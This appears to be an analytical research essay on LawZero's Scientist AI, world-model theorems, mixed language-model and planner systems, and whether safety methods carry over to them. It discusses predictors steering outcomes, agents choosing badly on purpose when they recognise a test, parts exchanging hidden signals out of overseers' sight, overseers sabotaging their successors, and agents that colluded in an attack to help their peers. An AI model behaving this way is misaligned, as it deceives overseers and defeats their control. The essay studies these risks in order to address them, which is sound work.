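Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from donors, to develop Scientist AI. LawZero has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

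LawZero's work on Scientist AI has so far been theoretical, and the 2026 safety paper has no experiments. LawZero has also published an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal numbers at one sentence and asked it which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. The result may be relevant to whether models can detect that they are in training, but the experiment doesn't test Scientist AI.

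Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes LawZero's immediate aim as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

LawZero's safety argument depends on how it builds that product. The 2026 paper says the Predictor should not start from a pretrained language model, although experiments that start from one could provide useful evidence. But Bengio has said that open-source models will train LawZero's system, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Starting from such a model would save a lot of work, but the safety argument relies on a network that starts with random weights and so has no habits from earlier training.

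### The argument for a pure predictor

The case for Scientist AI comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system trained only to be accurate about a fixed set of data has no stake in what happens next.
2. If its uncertainty is well calibrated, it will be cautious about things it doesn't understand.
3. Predictions are useful enough to do much of the work people want from AI, and to supervise agents that do the rest.
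4. So people could get many of the benefits of advanced AI without giving it goals of its own.

### Predictions that change what happens

The first premise looks doubtful because predictions affect the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays badly to be proved right.

A predictor could do something similar with advice. Suppose the hospital scores its predictions against what happens after each order. One supplier is late 10% of the time and another is always late. If the predictor reports these rates honestly, the pharmacists choose the first supplier, and the predictor's average squared error is 0.09. If it reports a 100% chance of a late delivery from the first supplier and 99% from the second, they choose the second, the delivery is late, and the error is only 0.0001. Because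 the pharmacists didn't order from the first supplier, nobody finds out that its figure was false.

Bengio and his co-authors try to prevent this with a rule called consequence-invariance. The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset that its own predictions can't affect. The rule also forbids developers from choosing between versions based on how accurate their predictions were after release, though developers can add those results to the training data for a later version. A hospital that tried ten versions for a month and kept the most accurate one would break the rule, even though most engineers would consider that good practice.

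The rule removes the reward for steering events, but an honest prediction can still change them. Suppose the wards start hoarding if the forecast risk of a shortage is 50% or more. The real risk is 80% if they hoard and 10% if they don't. Forecasts of 10% and 80% would both be accurate, so accuracy can't determine which to publish. In LawZero's design, the program around the Predictor chooses by a written rule, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm.

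Sometimes no forecast is right. If the staff place an emergency order whenever the forecast is 30% or more, the real risk might be 5% with that order and 60% without it. The program could then publish 30%, the forecast with the smallest error, although the real risk would be 5%.

The paper also turns the rule into a formal test. If two futures differ only in ways that are equally likely under the starting assumptions, the Predictor has to treat them alike. For example, suppose a marker moves left or right at random, and publishing any probability between 25% and 75% makes that probability correct. A predictor that passes the test can't steer the marker to a chosen spot on the left, but it could still steer it back to the middle, because that treats both sides alike. The test defines neutrality only relative to the starting assumptions, much as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* would suggest.

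### Whether training could produce a hidden goal anyway

A network could still pick up a goal by accident during training. Bengio and colleagues address this with a theorem:

```
chance that training produces a dangerous predictor  ≤  C × R
```

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among random networks with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many mistakes that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those mistakes.

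Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm on a large scale, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, and this figure is a poor guide to real networks. A network that has learned the wrong concept of manipulation could make the same mistake on all 10,000 messages, and the chance of that might be closer to 1%. According to the paper, its bound weakens if dangerous errors lie in directions where networks vary easily, and tests could show that R is large but couldn't prove that it is small. The first premise is plausible because removing the reward for steering removes an obvious cause of hidden goals, but nobody has measured how much risk remains.

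The theorem is also limited to harms that require many coordinated mistakes or very large ones. It would cover a six-month scheme to hide shortages, but not an honest mistake about one patient's dose.

### How cautious the predictor would be

Calibration is measured on average over many predictions, so a well-calibrated predictor can still be overconfident in some cases. The paper argues that with enough training, the Predictor will very rarely be confident where an ideal reasoner with the same data would not be. However, even the ideal reasoner can miss a danger that the data doesn't reveal.

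As with a cost function, very rare errors matter if an agent searches for them. If one order in a million is harmful but gets a low risk estimate, pharmacists who propose ten orders a day would propose such an order about once every 270 years. An agent that generates a million orders and submits the cheapest one that passes could find one in an evening.

A guardrail also needs a safe alternative to whatever it blocks. The guardrail compares the risk of releasing a prediction with the risk of withholding it, and the paper assumes that withholding is the conservative choice. For an agent's actions, the paper says developers need a conservative default. In the stockroom, blocking tonight's order would raise the risk of a shortage tomorrow from 0.1% to 6.9%, so the default can't be to do nothing.

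### Choosing what to investigate

A scientist also has to decide which questions to pursue, and that seems to require goals. A mathematician whose method fails becomes less likely to try it on similar problems. This is a kind of reinforcement learning, and it is hard to see how anyone could become good at research without it.

The 2025 proposal answers that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs without a reinforcement learning agent. For example, a program could query the Predictor to find which experiment would most reduce the Predictor's uncertainty. Phoning the wards would be a good way to find out whether an outbreak has begun. Letting the shelf run empty might be just as informative, so the program would also have to check the risk of each experiment.

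This works when someone can list the possible experiments, but in open-ended research something has to invent them first. Fornasiere and colleagues would leave that to a separate generator, which doesn't need to be neutral because a neutral estimator judges whatever it produces. That is a good answer for ideas that are easier to check than to find, but it is less convincing for a long research programme, where the value of an early experiment may not be clear for years.

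### A planner in one line

The most serious objection is that separating knowledge from goals makes it easy to put a goal back. Anyone who can question the Predictor freely can write a simple planner:

```
plan = the candidate with the highest P(goal | plan)
```

It would have the Predictor's knowledge but none of the decent habits a language model picks up from human text, because LawZero trains the Predictor not to imitate people.

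LawZero's main reply is to restrict access and check each answer before releasing it. In its example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the program withholds it. If it released such estimates, the user could search for a plan by asking about a thousand procedures and keeping the best. Fornasiere and colleagues would also ban questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would proceed.

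These restrictions would stop casual misuse. But the 2026 paper doesn't cover deliberate misuse, and it acknowledges that many answers, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a larger risk. LawZero would also have to keep control of the weights, since anyone with a copy could remove the restrictions.

The other reply is that agency is safer when it is in code people can read. A pharmacist can understand and change a rule such as "place the cheapest order with a risk below 5%." This is an advantage over a language model, whose motives nobody can look up. But the search would still exploit errors in the Predictor's estimates, and somebody would have to define harm. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition that could withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a guardrail can work with an imperfect definition, which is reasonable when the guardrail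 checks a few proposals from people. Once a planner is attached, the problem is much the same as with LeCun's cost function.

### Competition from agents

Even if a pure predictor is safe, customers may prefer agents. A hospital that buys a predictor, for example, still has to decide what to order, while an agent would place the orders for it. LawZero's guardrail partly avoids this competition, because companies could add it to the agents they already sell. The paper also argues that Scientist AI could, in principle, predict at least as well as a language model with the same data and computing power, but doesn't test this.

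Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He has also said that LawZero hopes to use its early work to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. LawZero's public funding is about a fifth of what AMI Labs raised in March. A weaker predictor could still be useful in the stockroom, because predicting that an order will empty the emergency cupboard takes less ability than running the hospital's supply chain. It would be much less reliable against an agent that can disguise the effects of its orders.

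## Mixed systems and the transfer of existing safety methods

LawZero's Predictor would become a planner if somebody added a search algorithm to it, and language models, planners and symbolic programs are just as easy to combine. Companies that want a more capable system will probably mix them instead of choosing one. So we need to know how different these systems are, and whether safety methods developed for language models would still work on a combined system.

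### World models that nobody built

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate world model, however its developers built or trained it. A world model here means the probability of each possible result of each action. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and the probabilities never change.
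- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
- Given the same history and the same goal, the agent always does the same thing.
- For goals of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

The world model is recoverable, meaning that we can work it out from the agent's choices without looking inside the agent. Suppose a courier is on time 80% of the time, and we want to find out whether a stockroom agent has learned this. We tell the agent to press either a green or a red button, then book the courier ten times. If it presses green, it succeeds when at most k deliveries are on time, and if it presses red, it succeeds when more than k are.

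| k | Chance of success with green | Chance of success with red | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Red |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | Red |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | Green |

A competent agent switches from red to green between 7 and 8, which shows roughly how reliable it expects the courier to be. Similar questions about every action in every state give the whole model. The error in each recovered probability has a limit, where P is the true probability:

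```
error  ≤  √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

If the failure rate is 10%, the figure for the courier can be off by up to 20 percentage points when n is 10, and by up to 6 points when n is 100.

The limit is much less useful for rare events. If an order has a one-in-1,000 chance of poisoning a patient, the recovered probability at n = 100 can be off by about 0.5 percentage points, almost five times the true risk. An agent can therefore meet the assumptions without learning about the disasters that an overseer most wants to prevent.

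Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover a world model from an agent whose goals all concern the next state, even if the agent achieves them perfectly. They tested their method on agents in a random world with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

### How far the theorem reaches

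Language-model agents fit the assumptions only loosely. They accept a wide range of goals, but a short list of states can't describe a hospital, an agent sees only part of it, and language models choose their words partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that act randomly and see only part of the world, provided that δ is below one half. The goals must still refer to the real state of the world. If they refer only to what the agent observes, it can achieve them perfectly without knowing the real state. For example, an agent whose only job is to keep the stock record looking right needn't learn what is in the cupboard.

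The assumption about success rates is also very demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, among agents that react only to the present state and the goal, any imperfect agent will fail to meet it if goals can be long enough, because small losses build up. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance of success at each step has less than 1% of the best possible chance of completing 500 steps.

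Lu and colleagues therefore check an agent's knowledge one piece at a time. In a simulated maze, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were in places where its knowledge had passed the check. When told to find a pen and write on paper in places where its knowledge had failed, it often got stuck in loops. But the check requires the true probabilities or good estimates of them, so it can only confirm knowledge that people already have. Where people lack that knowledge, an agent's behaviour may fit a false world model as well as the true one.

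The result closest to language-model agents comes from Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They proved that an agent that can carry out a set of basic instructions given in words must have at least a partial world model, covering the actions those instructions involve. They also used a language model to predict the results of a robot arm's actions on a table. The robot planned better when it considered only actions likely to work.

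Even with these results, a language model is harder to inspect than a planner. The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. The person asking the questions supplies the list of states, so the method can't define harm or reveal a concept that the list leaves out. The method also relies on the agent choosing as well as it can, and an agent that recognised the questions as a test could choose badly on purpose.

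A world model would also reveal little about an agent's goals. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recovered world models from agents that estimate how well each action will turn out but have no separate world model. In a simple driving task, one agent had learned to reach certain positions and another to reach certain speeds, yet they contained nearly identical world models. Having a world model therefore doesn't clearly separate planners from other capable agents, although only a planner keeps its model in a separate part.

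### Proof checkers, programs and robots

The simplest mixed system is a language model paired with a proof checker. A mathematician sets the goal by stating a theorem, the language model searches for a proof, and the checker accepts or rejects each step. People can read the theorem and, with enough patience, the proof.

In another kind of mixed system, a language model writes a program for a planner, as in WorldCoder. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a language model that reads a game's rules and some sample play, then writes Python code for what each move does, which moves are legal and when the game ends. A tree search uses the code to choose moves. The rules set the goal, and people can read the code. But to make the search faster, the language model also writes code that roughly estimates who is winning, and a mistake in that estimate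 could change what the planner aims for.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeats the approach with tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. In testing, the finished programs predicted the result of every move correctly. At Connect Four, the planner beat the same language model playing directly by 29 games to 1, and all the paper's runs cost about $2 in total. But a planner using a program that passes this test can still lose. One likely reason is that the test covers only positions from sample play, while the planner's search also reaches other positions.

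Robotics has the widest range of mixed systems. A survey, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), notes that recent robot and video models do not clearly separate predicting the world, simulating it and acting in it. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller from the company Physical Intelligence that divides the work among several networks. One turns an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into subtasks such as "open the fridge door". An image generator, which serves as the world model, draws what the scene should look like after the subtask, and another network produces the movements. No part compares alternatives, so the image works more like an instruction than a forecast.

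The robot in *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) does compare alternatives. A language model proposes several subtasks, a world model generates a picture of each one's predicted result, and a scoring network rates the pictures. The search then extends the best branches. With three proposals per branch and two branches kept at each step, a search three subtasks deep covers only 15 candidates, each with a short description and a picture. A person could review all of them, but could hardly review the 9,000 plans in a typical LeWorldModel search. A search this small is also less likely to find candidates that the scoring network wrongly rates highly.

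However, the log has two gaps. The robot skips the search when the language model is confident in its first proposal, so there may be no alternatives to read. After a search, another model writes the final subtask, which doesn't have to be one of the candidates.

| Mixture | What sets the goal | What searches | What people can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model and proof checker | The theorem's statement | The language model | The statement, the proof and the verdict |
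| Language model that writes a program | The rules, as written in code | A tree search | The code and the predicted positions |
| π0.7 | An instruction in words | Nothing separate | Subtasks and pictures of the desired result |
| τ0-VLA | An instruction and a learned score | A search over subtasks | Subtasks, predicted pictures and scores |

### Keeping the words meaningful

A mixed system could keep the main advantages of both kinds of system. In the stockroom, a language model would turn the pharmacists' request into subtasks, a planner would work out the quantities, and the staff could read both the subtasks and the predicted stock levels. The natural-language prior would guide the planner through the wording of the subtasks. This works only if the words keep their usual meaning and any other signals between the language model and the planner have little effect.

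Joint training could undermine both conditions. Suppose engineers train the language model and the planner together to lower the hospital's costs. The language model sometimes writes "restock the antibiotic" and sometimes "top up the antibiotic", and the planner happens to use the emergency vials slightly more often after "top up". That saves delivery charges, so training favours the phrase and strengthens its effect. Eventually "top up" could mean "empty the emergency cupboard", and nobody reading the log would know. If engineers also let the parts exchange latent states, the language model could send the same signal without words.

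The robots of 2026 fall at different points between these outcomes. In τ0-VLA, the network that moves the robot receives only the chosen subtask from the part that plans, so the planning part influences movement only through those words. In π0.7, training the movement network does not alter the language part. This should help preserve what the language part learned from text, though the stated aim is stable training. But the movement network also receives all the language part's internal activations, so the written subtask is not its only source of information.

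There is some evidence that words have kept their meaning in π0.7. A person can supply the subtasks in place of the robot's planner, and Ai and colleagues coached the robot this way through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it hadn't learned. They could then train the planner on the coaching so that the robot did the task alone. If the robot had used words with private meanings, it would probably have struggled to follow a person's instructions. A more direct test would be to reword subtasks without changing their meaning and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

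*World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (2026) goes further towards a single system by training one model to produce subtasks, pictures of the desired result and movements together. The picture prediction influences the movements indirectly, so operators can turn off picture generation while the robot is working. What the model learned from predicting pictures still affects its behaviour, but overseers then have no pictures to check.

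A robot's forecast can mislead overseers even when they can see it. *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) describes cases where a robot's predicted video and planned movements look plausible and match each other, but both leave out the step that completes the task. For example, the video might show the robot carrying a box of vials to the shelf but never letting go of it. An overseer who compared the video with the planned movements would find no conflict.

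### Which safety methods would carry over

Many experiments on language models test things that don't depend on architecture, such as whether a system cheats when it can. Researchers could repeat many of them on planners and mixed systems if they could train these systems to behave in specific ways. How well this would work depends on the method.

Behavioural tests put a system in a situation that tempts it to misbehave and record what it does. They don't require access to the system's internals, so they can be used on planners as well as language models. They take more work to set up for a planner, though, because a language model can read a one-paragraph description of the situation, while a planner needs a simulated environment, such as a stockroom.

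Sparse decomposition looks inside a network. It rewrites the activations h as a sum of a few components from a long list:

```
h  ≈  f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + f_m·d_m      with nearly every f equal to zero
```

Each d is a fixed direction, and f is how active it currently is. Researchers try to name each direction by looking at the situations in which it becomes active. The method should work on other networks too, because any general system needs only a little of its knowledge at a time. But if other models spread concepts over many dimensions, as V-JEPA 2 does, a direction won't always match a single concept.

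Researchers also deliberately train misaligned models. For example, one team gives a model a hidden goal and another team tries to find it. Honesty training rewards a model for reporting what it did, such as disclosing a shortcut at the end of a task.

| Method | Planner | Neurosymbolic system | Mixture with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Yes, in simulations | Yes | Yes, for the whole and for each part |
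| Sparse decomposition | Probably, but names are harder to find | Yes, for the neural parts | Yes, including signals between the parts |
| Deliberately misaligned models | Yes, by changing the cost function or critic | Yes, by planting a bad rule or a wrong concept | Yes |
| Honesty training | Only if builders add a part that answers questions | Only if builders add such a part | Yes, for the language model |
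| Reading the chain of thought | No | Partly, where the system lists the rules it used | Partly, for reasoning and subtasks in words |

Honesty training has a weakness in mixed systems because a language model can honestly report what it knows and still be wrong about why the planner chose an order. Training a separate part to answer for the planner would bring back the problem of the human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. Tools that turn activations into text might help, but so far researchers have built them from copies of language models.

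### Results that may mean something else

A more serious worry is that the same test result may be less informative about a different kind of system. In language models, one bad habit is often a sign of others, as when training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile, so a test for flattery may reveal something about a model's general character. If a planner flattered people, that would show only that flattery served its objective in that test. A planner could also pass 1,000 tests for false stock entries because an honest plan served its objective best every time, then fail in the first week that a dishonest plan served it better.

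Behavioural tests may also miss abilities. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated arm to certain positions, recovered the agent's world model, and trained new controllers entirely inside that model. The new controllers were nearly optimal at reaching certain speeds, although the original agent had learned only about positions. Testing the agent's behaviour would not have shown that it contained enough knowledge to train controllers for speed.

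Preference training may be the existing safety method that transfers least well to planners. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes argues that it works on language models because it only slightly changes which of the behaviours learned in pretraining the model produces. If developers apply it too strongly, the model may start repeating a word such as "bean", which is useless but harmless. A planner has no pretrained behaviours to draw on, so training has to shape its behaviour much more strongly. Byrnes expects that a powerful planner with a badly designed reward would competently pursue some strange goal instead of producing nonsense.

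He also expects future systems to keep changing their weights as they work. Researchers would then have to repeat behavioural tests and recheck readouts, and a planner might change most when it discovers an option the tests don't cover.

### Language models as overseers

Even if a safety method doesn't carry over from language models to planners, the language models themselves might help. A trusted one could read a planner's code, examine its decoded predictions and write tests for it much faster than people could. But language models will probably also help build their successors, and a misaligned one could sabotage that work. A language model overseeing a planner would need to have no bad intentions, and would also need to work hard on questions where nobody can check its answers and admit when it hadn't found an answer.

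Byrnes doubts that this would help much. He considers current language models trustworthy enough but not capable enough to make a large difference, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak version of the future AI he expects trustworthy. But the language models that proved old conjectures in 2026 are far more capable than those he was writing about. The Hugging Face attack also makes it harder to call language models trustworthy, especially since METR thinks some agents joined in partly to help their peers.

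He also thinks that supervising a stronger AI could corrupt an overseer that was trustworthy at first. As the stronger AI finds new options and new ways of describing the world, the overseer has to learn them too, and its motives may shift. Byrnes's point that learning a fact needn't create a desire suggests a limit to this risk, though he makes an exception for pretraining on text. Developers could reduce the risk by keeping the overseer's weights fixed, but the overseer would then have trouble understanding a planner that kept learning.

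Byrnes therefore objects to the common hope that a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one by examining a small sample of its decisions at length. He imagines an AI that has spent six months working out a strategy for a start-up. Every decision builds on what it has learned along the way, so checking 0.1% of its decisions is hardly easier than redoing the whole project. In the stockroom, a planner might order an unfamiliar substitute because of how 200 patients responded to it in the spring. A language model that saw only the order couldn't tell whether it was clever or dangerous.

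This objection is strong for long-term strategy but weak where the overseer can judge a result without knowing its history. A language model needs no background to notice that a plan empties the emergency cupboard. It could also look up the 200 patients if the planner kept what it learned about them in a database. A mixed system that stores new knowledge as text or records would therefore be much easier to oversee than one that stores it in its weights.
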